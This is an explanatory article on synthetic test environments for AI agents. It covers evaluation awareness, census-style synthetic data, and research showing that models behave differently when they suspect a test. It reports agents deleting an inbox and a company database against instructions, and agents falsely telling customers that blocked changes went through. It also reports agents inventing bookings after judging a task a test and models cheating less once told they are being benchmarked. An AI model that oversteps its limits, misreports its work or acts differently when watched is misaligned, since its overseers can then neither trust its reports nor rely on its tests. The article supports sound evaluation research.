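# Realistic synthetic environments for testing AI agents when the real workplaces are private

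## What agent evaluations need, and why real workplaces are closed to them

A synthetic environment is an artificial workplace for testing an AI agent. It contains made-up versions of what the agent would deal with in real use, such as emails, customer records, source code, policy documents and colleagues who reply to messages. Evaluators build these environments because they can seldom get access to real workplaces, which hold other people's private information and which an untested agent could damage. A model may recognise an artificial-looking environment as a test and behave differently from how it would at work, but an environment that closely copies a real firm may reveal information the firm has to keep private.

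An *agent* is an AI model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools and reading their results. A *tool* is a function that connects the model to other software, such as one that searches a mailbox or changes a row in a database. The *deployment environment* is everything the agent can read or act on in real use, including its instructions, the users, the tools, and the files and records with their history. The *transcript* is the full record of one run, including its messages, tool calls and tool results.

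An *evaluation* sets the agent a task and scores what it does. For a plain chatbot, asking a question and marking the answer may be enough. Agents need more, and *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares the difference to that between examining an engine and examining a whole car under various driving conditions. One reason is that an agent can say it has done something it hasn't. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, therefore separates the transcript from the *outcome*, which is the state of the environment when the run ends. An agent can write that it has booked a flight while the database holds no reservation. To catch that, the evaluator needs a database where a reservation could exist. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026), a set of 555 customer-record tasks from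 the software company Salesforce, looks beyond the outcome and also assesses the route the agent took, its compliance with policy and its operational viability.

### A complaint about a coffee machine

A firm of about 400 people that sells kitchen appliances online might put an agent on its complaints desk. The agent would work in a shared mailbox and a ticket system, where each complaint has a numbered file with a status and staff notes. It could look up orders and refunds in a customer table, read a folder of policy documents, and message colleagues, including a team leader who must approve any refund above €150.

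On 4 June a customer writes that a €240 coffee machine delivered on 23 April leaks, and asks for a refund. Until 12 May the firm refunded the full price of a faulty machine if the customer reported the fault within 60 days of delivery. It then cut the limit to 30 days for all open complaints and offered free repairs for faults reported later.

An agent that has the complaint and an old copy of the policy pays €240, because 42 days have passed and the old limit was 60. With the current policy, it refuses the refund and offers a repair. If it also finds an email of 9 May in which the customer reported the same leak 16 days after delivery, the full refund is due after all. But the refund record shows that a colleague already sent the customer €40 for the leak on 13 May. Earlier payments are deducted from a refund, so the correct amount is €200, and the team leader has to approve it.

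An evaluator who gave the agent only the complaint and a policy file would test only reading comprehension. The hard part of the job is discovering that some other record matters. To test that, the environment needs to contain the other records, along with many irrelevant ones to search through.

Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues (2026) built a very similar case in *Era by Eon*. They work at Eon, whose software generates a fictional company and imitates the business applications it uses. In one question, the agent must work out what service credit a customer is owed. The contract record lists the credit as 0, but on a recorded sales call the account manager had promised five percentage points for every month of the contract in which the customer opened an urgent support ticket, up to fifteen. The help desk holds four urgent tickets, each from a different month, so the customer is owed the maximum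 of 15 percent. The agent has to combine information from three systems, and the most obvious one, the contract record, is misleading. Across eight such questions, the best of 12 agents was right in 18 of 24 attempts, while agents using four of the six underlying models never got more than 6 of 24.

An agent may need many documents to complete a single task. *$\tau$-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) contains 698 linked documents written for an imaginary bank's help desk, and a task requires 18.6 of them on average, plus between nine and ten tool calls.

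A realistic environment also needs colleagues, because some rules are known only to particular people and never written down. In *$\tau^\tau$-Bench*, Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) had AI systems build customer-service agents from a business's scattered records. In some tasks, they removed part of the requirements from the records so that only a simulated client knew them. The finished agents scored 0.16 on average when the AI never questioned the client and 0.50 when it asked four or more questions. Some of that gap may come from stronger systems asking more questions, but it could not have been measured in an environment with nobody to ask.

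### Four qualities of an environment

The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) evaluates environments by their correctness, diversity, complexity and fidelity.

Correctness is the most basic requirement. Actions must have valid effects, every task must have a solution, and the grading must reward the right result. On the complaints desk, a refund the agent enters has to show up the next time it looks, and the grader has to accept €200 and reject €240. τ-bench is a widely used set of customer-service tasks. Even after other researchers revised it, it still contains tasks that no agent can solve or that lack a fixed right answer, according to *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese adaptation. Anthropic describes a subtler fault in a successor of τ-bench, where the model Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the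 airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer.

Diversity means broad coverage without near-duplicates. A thousand tasks about leaking coffee machines would all measure the same skill. Complexity means suitable difficulty, since an evaluator learns little from a task that every agent solves or that none can. Tasks that were once suitable become too easy as models improve. Gruenbaum and colleagues added their questions about hidden facts because, once agents could run code, the four strongest models each answered 22 to 25 of 27 older questions correctly, and these scores were too close to rank the models.

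Li and colleagues distinguish fidelity, which is how closely a simulation resembles the real system, from correctness. A simulated refund tool may work without error and still behave differently from the firm's own tool, which might time out after issuing a refund. They consider the methods for checking correctness established, but work on the other three qualities still preliminary.

Realism and control can also conflict. Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues write that they gave up some realism for control. They made sure that every policy fact was either in a record or known to the client, and they checked the records for consistency, because otherwise nobody could have graded the result. Real firms have unwritten rules and documents that contradict each other. The data can also be too sparse for the company they describe. The fictional company behind the service-credit question has a nominal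 1,000 employees, 3,000 support tickets and 3,506 recorded calls, but its data contain records for only 40 employees. Such details matter more when testing AI models than when testing most software because of *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability or tendency to recognise that it is being tested.

### Why the real systems stay closed

A test inside the real workplace would have perfect fidelity, but it would also expose the workplace to the agent. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, let an agent into her real inbox after weeks of successful trials in a test inbox. Goldman (2026) reported in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the agent deleted her mail, although she had told it to wait for her confirmation. In a post that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced, Yue explained that the real inbox was "too huge", so the program running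 the agent had to condense its earlier history to make room and lost her instruction. The test inbox had never been big enough to trigger this, so the trials missed the failure.

At a firm, an agent can destroy more than an inbox. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, reported in April 2026 that a coding agent had wiped the company's live database and its backups with a single call. The outage lasted 30 hours.

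*An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 current models on ordinary business requests in simulated versions of Salesforce, the help desk Zendesk, the chat system Slack and other products. A layer between the agent and the systems blocked and recorded every attempted change. Of 2,304 runs that produced an answer, 918 (40%) contained a violation. This figure doesn't estimate the rate in daily work, because each task contained something that could lead the agent astray. The blocking also contributed, because the most common violation was a false claim about an action or a record, typically an agent telling a customer that a blocked change had gone through. But in 249 runs the agent sent sensitive data to the wrong audience, or tried to, and a real company might have had nothing in place to stop those messages.

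Even if an agent only reads, the firm still has to consider who else will see the data. The complaints mailbox contains customers' names, home addresses, bank details and occasionally medical reasons for a late return. Customers supplied these details so that the firm could deal with their complaints, and data-protection law in many countries limits what else the firm may do with them. The firm's data also includes trade secrets, such as supplier prices and fault rates that would interest a competitor, and rules for spotting fraudulent claims that stop working once fraudsters know them. Giving outsiders access is also a security risk, because old emails and tickets tend to contain passwords and access links, and each outside tester's account gives attackers another way in. Contracts with suppliers, business customers and software vendors often forbid the firm to share what it holds, even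 when its managers would be willing.

Live systems would make poor tests even if they weren't private, because nobody can reproduce them. Li and colleagues mention this problem alongside cost, safety and privacy. Once the first agent has refunded the €200, the ticket is closed and the second agent starts with different records. To compare two models, an evaluator needs a workplace that they can reset.

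### Who can see what

Some testers have more access to real workplaces than others. Three parties have an interest in testing agents, and each has a different part of what a good evaluation needs.

The AI developer has the model and often has records of how people use it. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) describes this position from inside OpenAI. A developer can sample real conversations from its own products and count the failures in them. Because those conversations are private, it usually cannot share them with outside researchers, and rival developers cannot share theirs with one another. But the developer sees only what went through the model. If the complaints agent never opened the email of 9 May, that email appears in no transcript, and the mistaken offer of a repair looks to the developer like a correct application of the policy.

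The firm that deploys the agent has the whole environment, including the email the agent missed. It can copy its ticket system to an isolated server and run tests there without disclosing anything. But it doesn't know how the developer trained the model, has only one workplace to test in, and has little reason to publish a bad result. The firm is the *custodian* of the data, the body that holds the confidential material and is responsible for it. A developer is likewise the custodian of its users' conversations.

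The outside evaluator may be a university group, a testing company or a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute. Governments and the public look to it for a judgement independent of the seller and the buyer, but it has less to work with than either. It can reach the model through the interface that paying customers use, or by agreement with the developer, but it has no complaints desk in which to test it. Public data do not make up for this when the model is an agent. When Sheahan and Carroll used a public collection of chats to predict how often OpenAI's models misbehave in real use, their errors were about 37 times larger in the categories closest to agent work than in the rest.

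So the outside evaluator builds a stand-in, either from imagination or with help from a custodian, and realism conflicts with confidentiality. The appliance firm's complaints desk would be convincing because of details such as the €150 approval limit, the sudden cluster of leaks in one model of machine, the abbreviations staff use in ticket notes, and the long quarrel with a delivery company that half the notes allude to. Many of these are also the details the firm would least like outsiders to see, and removing customers' names does little to solve that problem. Replacing the details with generic ones protects the firm's secrets but makes the stand-in begin to read like a training exercise.

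Census bureaus have faced a similar problem for much longer. Researchers want detailed records about people and businesses, but the bureaus have promised to keep those records confidential. In the 1990s, statisticians proposed publishing artificial records in place of the real ones, and some bureaus have since tried this.

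## How models recognise a test environment

A census bureau's artificial records only have to satisfy the people who analyse them, but an agent works inside the artificial records of its test environment. While searching for a coffee machine's refund history, for example, it also comes across evidence about whether the firm exists. Researchers disagree about how much this matters, partly because the term *evaluation awareness* covers four things that don't necessarily occur together.

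### Classifying, saying, believing and acting

Suppose the appliance firm is a stand-in and an agent has just handled the complaint about the leak. If the evaluator shows it the transcript and asks whether this was a test, a correct answer shows that the agent can *classify* the transcript. The agent may also have written in its reasoning, unprompted, that the customer looks invented, which researchers call *verbalised* awareness. Or it may have written nothing of the kind while its *activations*, the internal numbers a model computes as it reads, resembled those it produces for known tests. Here, a silent belief means only this resemblance. Finally, the agent may have acted on the belief, for example by refusing a refund that it would have paid to a real customer.

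An agent's belief that it is being tested distorts the result only if the agent acts on it. Acting on the belief is also the hardest of the four to measure, because nobody can see what the agent would have done if it had believed the same situation was real. Measuring one of the others instead is risky. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports Nayan and colleagues' finding that recognising a test, acting on the recognition and controlling it are separate abilities that vary independently.

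Classification is the easiest to measure. In 2025, Needham and colleagues tested nine models on 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use. The usual score, AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), which introduced a successor to the dataset, reports that the best scores among the nine models were 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent transcripts. Li and colleagues showed 746 transcripts to 12 models, asked each model up to five questions about every transcript, and used the share of "evaluation" answers as its rating. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the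 newest model did best.

Such scores probably overstate what a model notices while it works, because the question suggests that there might be a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues treat them as an upper limit for unprompted recognition if the model answers honestly. The scores also depend on which AI model took part in the real conversations. In a side experiment, all six models rated sessions with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most genuine, so the benchmark partly measures reactions to one model's style.

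A model can be better than another at recognising tests even if it mentions them less often unprompted. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, placed models from 2025 in the role of a research assistant at an AI company, with opportunities to sabotage safety research. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.5% of cases, or 36.3% when it could reason before answering. A preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% and 17.1% of cases, respectively, but was slightly better than Sonnet at telling the tests from real work when asked directly. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the researchers had no access to its reasoning.

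In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for signs that six models believed they were being tested without saying so. The models were open-weight, so anyone can inspect their internals. The researchers recorded the activations for 16 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt described a real user and the other an AI evaluator, and averaged the difference. A *probe* then rates a new prompt by how far its activations lean towards the real-user or the evaluator side. In every model, the probe at the best layer separated ordinary chat requests from the questions of an honesty test with an AUROC above 0.7. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers to the honesty test contained no sign of awareness, and the probe's rating of a prompt barely predicted whether the model would mention a test (the correlation stayed below 0.19).

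This may show that models often hold the belief without stating it, or that the probe detects something simpler. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) argues from experiments on a Llama model that such probes can respond to the layout of benchmark questions, and chat requests differ from test questions in layout as well as in purpose.

Awareness of being tested is more common among the newest models. For the system card of Claude Mythos 5.2, the safety report published with the model, Anthropic had an investigator with tools for reading activations examine the transcripts of its automated audits. In 43% of them, a judge found internal signs that the model took the situation for a test and let this shape a concrete choice. The shares for three slightly older models were 36%, 35% and 32%. cheema (2026) reports these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation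 awareness* and objects that the card gives neither the direction nor the size of the change in behaviour. In June, Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator who declined to assess the alignment of an Anthropic model because the model spoke of being tested so often.

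### Cues in the surroundings and cues in the task

On the complaints desk, an agent might notice that the customers are called John Smith and Jane Doe, that all eleven emails in the mailbox are about the leak, that no colleague ever makes a typo, or that the order table gives a delivery date of 23 April but the next tool reply gives 25 April. These cues are in the task's surroundings, so with enough work an evaluator can remove them without changing the task.

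Other cues come from the task itself. Suppose the mailbox contains a memo in which the director admits to selling machines that catch fire, and another announcing that the firm will switch the agent off at noon. Even a perfectly realistic environment wouldn't make this convincing, because such things hardly ever happen to a complaints agent. But an evaluator who wants to know what an agent does when it discovers a crime has to include one.

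Souly and colleagues, who introduced this distinction, also tested it. They logged their institute's sessions with the coding agent Claude Code, had a model summarise the task in each session, and ran the same tasks again in simulated surroundings. Since the tasks matched, models could identify the simulation only by its surroundings. Most models did worse than chance at picking the simulated transcript out of a pair, and the best was right 62% of the time. The researchers then used the same surroundings for their sabotage scenarios, and every model became better at spotting the test. The models often cited the high stakes and the sensitive setting in their explanations.

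The team argues that some suspicion of this kind may be harmless. If a model would be just as suspicious of the same tasks in real use, its behaviour in the test is still representative. This argument holds for a disputed refund, which real agents handle every day, but not for the rare and dramatic situations that safety evaluators most want to know about, because an agent meets those far more often in tests than at work.

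*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* also found, in a survey of open-weight models, that the task's plausibility mattered more than the scenario's realism. Even the capable models stopped showing evaluation awareness when the researchers deleted instructions that prompted the model to reflect on its own thinking.

*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh et al., 2026) describes how the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea tested three models on 12 routine office and customer-service jobs. Each institute built its own environments and ran every job ten times per model. They used copies of common business software, disguised local web addresses and file paths that would have revealed the simulation, adjusted timestamps to fit each scenario, and left many irrelevant files in place.

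Agents rarely said they thought they were in a test, and did so in only one of the 12 jobs, which involved booking flights through a web browser. In one run, the site rejected a card number. The agent remarked that this seemed to be a test or demo site and started looking for a test payment button. In another run, the external booking page wouldn't open. The agent reasoned that "this is a demo/test environment", made up reservation details instead of trying again, and entered the flights in the user's calendar. Baek and colleagues found these cases by reading a tenth of the transcripts and then searching others for the same behaviour, so they may have missed some, and they could not have detected agents that believed they were in a test but didn't say so.

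The booking task posed no moral dilemma, but the agents took a rejected card and a dead link as signs of a test. Real websites regularly produce both, so an agent that interprets them this way could also invent a booking for a real traveller. Evaluators usually worry that agents will behave better when they recognise a test, but concluding that nothing was at stake made these agents careless.

### Which way recognition biases a result

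The usual worry is that agents behave better when they suspect a test, which makes them look safer than they are. *WARP*, a 2026 study of agents that use a web browser, offers some of the best evidence for this. It concerns *indirect prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or message so that the agent reads and obeys them. The study covers 4,608 runs by six leading models on four published benchmarks. On every benchmark, the models judged more than half of the runs to be evaluations when asked about their purpose.

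They then added a statement to one of the benchmarks, DoomArena, telling the agent that it was in an evaluation. The attack success rate fell by 10.9 points from 22.3%, a drop of nearly half. An unrelated addition of the same length had no such effect, so the agents were reacting to the mention of a test and not just to a longer prompt. But this measures only the effect of telling an agent about a test. Agents that already suspected one were present both with and without the statement, so it remains unknown how much their own suspicion had lowered the rate.

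The researchers also built 50 new browser tasks with fewer signs of a test. Attacks on the same six models succeeded 80.7% of the time on these tasks, against 22.3% on DoomArena and 27.0% on another benchmark, WASP. The new tasks were meant to be harder to withstand as well as more realistic, so the gap can't be attributed to realism alone. Stronger attacks probably account for most of the 58-point gap to DoomArena, since an explicit announcement moved the rate by about 11 points.

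A small experiment on cheating supports the same conclusion. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gave Claude models a programming task with a tempting forbidden shortcut. Adding a line that said the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but its predecessor Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a couple of days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. If it holds up, a problem that hardly affected tests of one model became serious with the next release.

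*StealthEval*, a 2025 workshop paper, found evidence of the opposite, that tests make models look worse than they are. It started with 371 role-play prompts that looked like tests. A model rewrote each prompt seven times in a more natural style, and a probe selected the version that looked most like real use. With the rewritten prompts, honest answers rose by 5.26 points on average, deceptive ones fell by 12.40 and refusals rose by 6.38. *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues, 2025), a longer version of the work, reported larger shifts of 12.63, 25.49 and 12.82 points.

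The paper's examples suggest that deception may have fallen because the rewrites changed the model's role. One original prompt tells the model that it is an employee who missed a deadline and wants to avoid the blame, and the manager then asks what happened. Claude stayed in the role and blamed technical problems, which counted as deception. In the rewritten prompt, a person who missed a deadline asks what to tell the manager, and Claude recommended owning up, which counted as honesty. Playing a liar and advising a worried employee are different tasks, and a model could answer both this way without considering whether it was being tested. The probe's ratings also changed much less than the behaviour did. The share of prompts above its threshold for real use rose by 11.6 percentage points, from 14.8% to 26.4%, while deception fell by more than 25 points. Xiong and colleagues checked all the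 rewrites by hand and judged that they kept the original intent, but the change of role still makes the result weak evidence about evaluation awareness.

Detecting a test could still affect a model's behaviour in either direction. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* points out that the model may try to pass the test, or may comply with a harmful request because no real harm seems possible. The effect depends a lot on what the model thinks the test is for. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* sorted the remarks Qwen3-32B made about being tested. When the model thought the user was testing its ability to follow instructions, its compliance rate was 24 to 46 percentage points higher than when it thought the user was testing its boundaries. The paper also tested 11 such remarks by inserting them at the start of the model's reasoning, and 10 of them shifted compliance in the predicted direction.

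In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI found much the same with agents, after noticing that six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real work. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was about changed the success rate substantially, with correct and false descriptions moving it in opposite directions.

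Agents that recognise a test can make different mistakes depending on what they think it is for, so an evaluator can't correct for awareness by adding or subtracting a fixed number of points. On the invented complaints desk, an agent that suspects a check on the 30-day limit may refuse the refund. One that suspects a check on customer service may pay the full €240, and one that takes the task for a demonstration may make up the team leader's approval.

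Of the three experiments that simply told agents they were being tested, two found better behaviour in at least one model, one found no significant change, and none found worse behaviour. The effect is less predictable when an agent comes to suspect a test by itself, because it also guesses the test's purpose and may guess wrong. Evaluators would learn more from running each environment with and without an added cue, and recording what the agent thought was being tested, than from reporting how often it mentioned a test.

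### Attempts to remove the cues

The other response is to make the environment more convincing. In *It's hard to make scheming evals look realistic for LLMs*, Ivanov and Kadochnikov (2025) tried to do this by rewriting scenarios from the testing organisation Apollo Research. In these scenarios, an agent learns that the company's goals contradict the agent's instructions and that it could disable the system that monitors it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet put the probability that Apollo's scenarios were tests at 0.9 to 0.98, compared with mostly 0.1 to 0.35 for real prompts.

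They passed Claude's reasons to an editing model, which rewrote each scenario to remove the cues. After three to five rounds, Claude was as sure as before, and the scenarios had changed so much that they barely worked as tests. The researchers then doubled the length of the prompts twice with background material, added a second change of goals, toned down the dilemma, and put in jargon and typing errors. Together, these changes lowered the probability to between 0.80 and 0.90.

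When Claude explained why it suspected a test, it cited the contradiction between its instructions and what came later in 97% of cases and the threats against the AI in 89%, both of which are part of the task. It mentioned the artificial arrangement of documents and emails in 74% of cases, and in 31% it said the scenario was too complete, with every element a test would need. One of the researchers added in the discussion below the article that Claude stopped suspecting a test when the editor was free to drop the conflict, but the scenario then no longer tested anything.

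A reader who had done similar work objected that the measure may hide progress. In that reader's experience, recent Claude models gave values of either 0.7 to 0.9 or 0.1 to 0.3, with little in between, so a small decline could mean that a scenario was close to the point where the model's suspicion drops sharply. The researcher agreed that this was an important point.

Rewriting was more successful with cues in the surroundings. Petri is an open-source tool from Anthropic in which one AI model, the auditor, writes the users' messages to the tested model and acts as a *tool simulator*, making up the replies that real tools would give. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a filter that checks each of the auditor's moves before the tested model sees it and sends back any that seem implausible to be rewritten. The developers also revised the *seeds*, the short instructions from which the auditor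 develops a scenario, by adding specific names and places, deleting phrases that hinted at a lack of supervision, and moving the opportunities for misconduct to a later and less conspicuous point.

On Claude models, the filter alone reduced awareness by a median of 37.2% relative to the earlier version, the new seeds alone by 21.7%, and both together by 47.3%. The developers targeted the awareness that models expressed in their reasoning, and had no concrete evidence of how much unexpressed awareness had fallen. Misbehaviour rates stayed about the same for most of the ten models they tested. Either awareness had not influenced behaviour much, or the models that no longer mentioned a test still behaved as if they were in one.

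Realism also made good behaviour harder to measure. Several models now took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative, but the transcripts suggested to the developers that some had overlooked the opportunity, because it now came late and lay among routine material. Such a run is not evidence of good behaviour, since the agent never noticed the temptation.

Another method uses extra computation to refine each of the auditor's moves. The auditor drafts a message or tool reply, the tested model criticises its realism, the auditor tries again, and the tested model picks the more convincing version. Several of these comparisons can run in parallel, with a knockout round between the winners. In trials with Petri, this roughly halved stated awareness of being tested. In three of four models, it also tripled the realism win rate, which is the share of pairs in which a judge takes the test transcript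 for the real one. The rate stayed below 50%, the level at which the judge can't tell the two apart, and each further gain required multiplying the computation. Misbehaviour rose slightly in two Claude models and fell slightly in GPT-5.5.

The same computation can instead be used for more attempts at provoking misconduct. In the trials, this turned up more bad behaviour, but in less realistic scenarios. It is probably the better use as long as models seldom change their conduct when they suspect a test, and a poor one once they do so regularly. Refinement also has a weakness, because it relies on the tested model to report honestly what looks false, and a model with the goal of recognising its tests would have a reason to leave some of the signs in place by not reporting them.

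Rewriting, filtering and repeated criticism all start from an invented scenario and rely only on a model's opinion to find its flaws. A custodian's records are a better guide because they show how real customers, staff and software behave.

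## Synthetic data as census bureaus make it

Census bureaus and other statistical agencies make artificial records by fitting statistical models to real records and drawing new values from the models. The technique comes from a method for filling gaps in surveys. If some people refuse to state their income, a statistician can use their age, job and education to estimate a range of likely incomes for each person, then fill the gap with a random draw from that range.

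In 1993 the statistician Donald Rubin proposed doing this for whole datasets. As Reiter recounts in *Synthetic Data*, the agency would draw a new random sample from its list of the population, fill in all the answers using models fitted to the real survey, and publish several datasets made this way. This is called *full synthesis*. In the same journal issue, Roderick Little proposed *partial synthesis*, which keeps the original participants and replaces only some of their values. The US Federal Reserve uses Little's method for its survey of household finances, replacing the dollar amounts most likely to identify someone.

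Most statisticians doubted at first that any agency would publish synthetic data. Older methods of protection alter real records slightly, by capping large values, swapping values between records or adding random noise. These methods were unsuitable for the Longitudinal Business Database, which holds the yearly payroll and staff numbers of every American business establishment with paid employees since 1975. The figures come from tax files, so the Census Bureau may not publish an establishment's real values or even reveal that the establishment filed taxes. Capping would have left many figures exact. Enough swapping to protect the data would have destroyed the relationships between columns, and only very large amounts of noise could have disguised the biggest employers. According to Reiter, the Bureau and the tax authority would release a public version only if it was synthetic.

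### Building a table one column at a time

Modelling every column of a table at once is difficult. *Sequential synthesis* splits the task into a chain of smaller models:

$$f(x_1, x_2, x_3) = f(x_1)\, f(x_2 \mid x_1)\, f(x_3 \mid x_1, x_2)$$

The left side is the probability of a complete row with three values, and the vertical bar means "given". The equation is exact, but the agency introduces errors when it estimates each factor on the right.

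Suppose the appliance firm wants an artificial version of 1,000 closed complaints, with columns for the product, the outcome and the refund. Half of the real complaints concern coffee machines and half concern kettles, so the firm picks one of the two with equal probability for each artificial row. Next it models the outcome given the product. In the real table, 20% of the coffee machine complaints and 80% of the kettle complaints led to a refund, and the rest led to a repair. An artificial row with a coffee machine therefore gets a refund with probability 0.2.

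The amount comes last, given both the product and the outcome. Real refunds averaged €200 for coffee machines, with a standard deviation of €40, and €35 for kettles, with a standard deviation of €8. The firm draws each amount from a bell curve with these values. It also sets two rules. A repair has no refund, and a refund can't exceed the price of the dearest product of its type, which is €300 for coffee machines. Four artificial rows might look like this:

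| Product | Outcome, given the product | Refund, given both |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee machine | Repair | None (rule) |
| Kettle | Refund | €31 |
| Coffee machine | Refund | First draw €308 (above the limit), second draw €187 |
| Kettle | Refund | €42 |

The firm fits each model to the real rows, then applies it to the values already drawn for the artificial row, which keeps that row's values consistent with one another.

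Hu, Akande and Wang (2020), in *Multiple Imputation and Synthetic Data Generation with the R Package NPBayesImputeCat*, call impossible combinations of values *structural zeros*. Their examples include a dead patient with a pulse and a son older than his biological father. An agency has to distinguish structural zeros from possible combinations that don't occur in its data, because a synthetic file may contain the possible ones.

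Real projects use regressions or decision trees instead of the simple averages above. A decision tree repeatedly splits the records into groups with similar values. The order in which columns are synthesised also matters. Hu and Bowen (2023) note in *Advancing Microdata Privacy Protection* that columns synthesised early usually keep more of the original information.

Reiter warns that any relationship missing from the models will also be missing from the synthetic data. If the appliance firm modelled refunds from the outcome alone, the synthetic data would include some €200 refunds for kettles. If no column recorded the model number, the data would not show the sudden cluster of leaks in one model of coffee machine.

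### Why agencies release several copies

Any single artificial table differs from the models' predictions by chance. The models' settings are also uncertain. For example, the 20% refund rate for coffee machines is an estimate from 500 complaints. The agency therefore makes several copies of the table and draws new settings at random for each, so one copy might use a refund rate of 18% and another 22%. Hu and Bowen give three, five, ten and twenty as common numbers of copies.

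The user runs the same analysis on each of the $m$ copies. Copy number $l$ gives an estimate $q_l$ and a variance $u_l$, which is the square of the estimate's standard error. The user then calculates three quantities:

- $\bar q$, the average of the $m$ estimates, which serves as the final estimate
- $b = \sum_l (q_l - \bar q)^2/(m-1)$, the variance between the copies
- $\bar u$, the average of the $m$ variances $u_l$

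The variance of the final estimate depends on the type of synthesis. Hu and colleagues give $T_f$ for full and $T_p$ for partial synthesis:

$$T_f = \left(1 + \frac{1}{m}\right) b - \bar u \qquad\qquad T_p = \frac{b}{m} + \bar u$$

In partial synthesis, $\bar u$ stands for the ordinary sampling error of the real survey, and $b/m$ adds the noise that remains after averaging $m$ copies. In full synthesis, every copy is a new sample of people, so the differences between copies include a sampling error of size $\bar u$ that is unrelated to the original survey. Subtracting $\bar u$ from $b$ leaves the uncertainty that comes from the original survey, and $b/m$ again adds the remaining noise.

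Suppose four copies give average coffee-machine refunds of €194, €197, €203 and €206, each with a variance of 16 (a standard error of €4). The final estimate is their mean, €200. The deviations from it are −6, −3, 3 and 6, so $b = (36 + 9 + 9 + 36)/3 = 30$. For partial synthesis, the variance is $30/4 + 16 = 23.5$ and the standard error is €4.85. For full synthesis, the variance is $1.25 \times 30 - 16 = 21.5$ and the standard error is €4.64.

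A user with only one copy would see a standard error of €4. The true figure under partial synthesis would be about €6.80, because all of $b$ now counts towards the variance ($30 + 16 = 46$). But the user can't calculate $b$ from a single copy, so they couldn't discover the mistake.

Four copies are too few for full synthesis in Rubin's sense. The variance formula subtracts one uncertain quantity from another, so the result is very uncertain. The usual correction for this widens the 95% interval to about €60 either side of the estimate, compared with €10 for partial synthesis. The formula can also produce a negative variance, in which case statisticians use a substitute.

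The correct formula depends on how the agency made the data, not on what it calls them. Hu and Bowen note that many people now call a file "fully synthetic" if every value in it is artificial, even if the agency never drew a new sample of people. The formula for partial synthesis applies to such a file.

An evaluator who tests an agent on one artificial complaints desk has the same problem as the user with one copy. Suppose the agent mishandles 6 of 100 complaints. Testing more complaints on the same desk would make this figure more precise but couldn't show whether it depends on a quirk of that desk, such as a folder name that makes the new refund policy easy to find. So the evaluator builds three more desks from the same description, with different names, folders and past correspondence, and tests the agent on 100 complaints at each. It mishandles 8, 19 and 23 of them, respectively.

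If all four desks were equally difficult, chance would give their error rates a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. The actual standard deviation is 8.3 points, so the agent's performance depends on details that the evaluator had thought unimportant. The average error rate of 14%, with a standard error of about 4 points, is a better summary than the 6% from the first desk. Comparing the differences between environments with those expected from chance works just as well here, although the agencies' formulas don't apply because they assume that the copies come from a model of real records.

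### The SIPP Synthetic Beta

The US Census Bureau's SIPP Synthetic Beta shows how accurate synthetic records can be. The Survey of Income and Program Participation (SIPP) asks American households about their income and the government benefits they receive. According to the bureau's *Synthetic SIPP Data*, the confidential file used to make the synthetic one links the survey answers to employers' wage statements from tax records and to Social Security's records of retirement and disability benefits.

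Abowd, Stinson and Benedetto (2006), in *Final Report to the Social Security Administration*, describe how the project began. A committee of four government bodies wanted to publish the linked records for research on retirement and disability. But the Census Bureau had already published the survey answers without names, so anyone could have matched people across the two files. The committee could safely have added only a few survey columns to the tax and benefit records, so it agreed to let the Bureau try synthetic data.

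The 2006 version arranged its logical rules in a nine-level tree, with columns that depend on no others, such as date of birth, at the top. Whether a person married a second time depends on whether they married once, and the details of a second marriage stay blank for everyone who didn't have one. The Bureau fitted separate models to narrowly defined groups of people. Two 64-processor computers took about two months to fill the gaps in all 616 variables and another three weeks to produce 16 synthetic copies. A few columns, including gender and marital status, kept their real values.

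The Bureau released the current version, 7.0, in 2018. It covers about 783,000 people from nine survey rounds that began between 1984 and 2008. In each of its four synthetic files, every column and the pattern of missing answers are artificial. *The Creation and Use of the SIPP Synthetic Beta v7.0* calls the data fully synthetic, though the Bureau replaced the values in existing records rather than drawing a new population.

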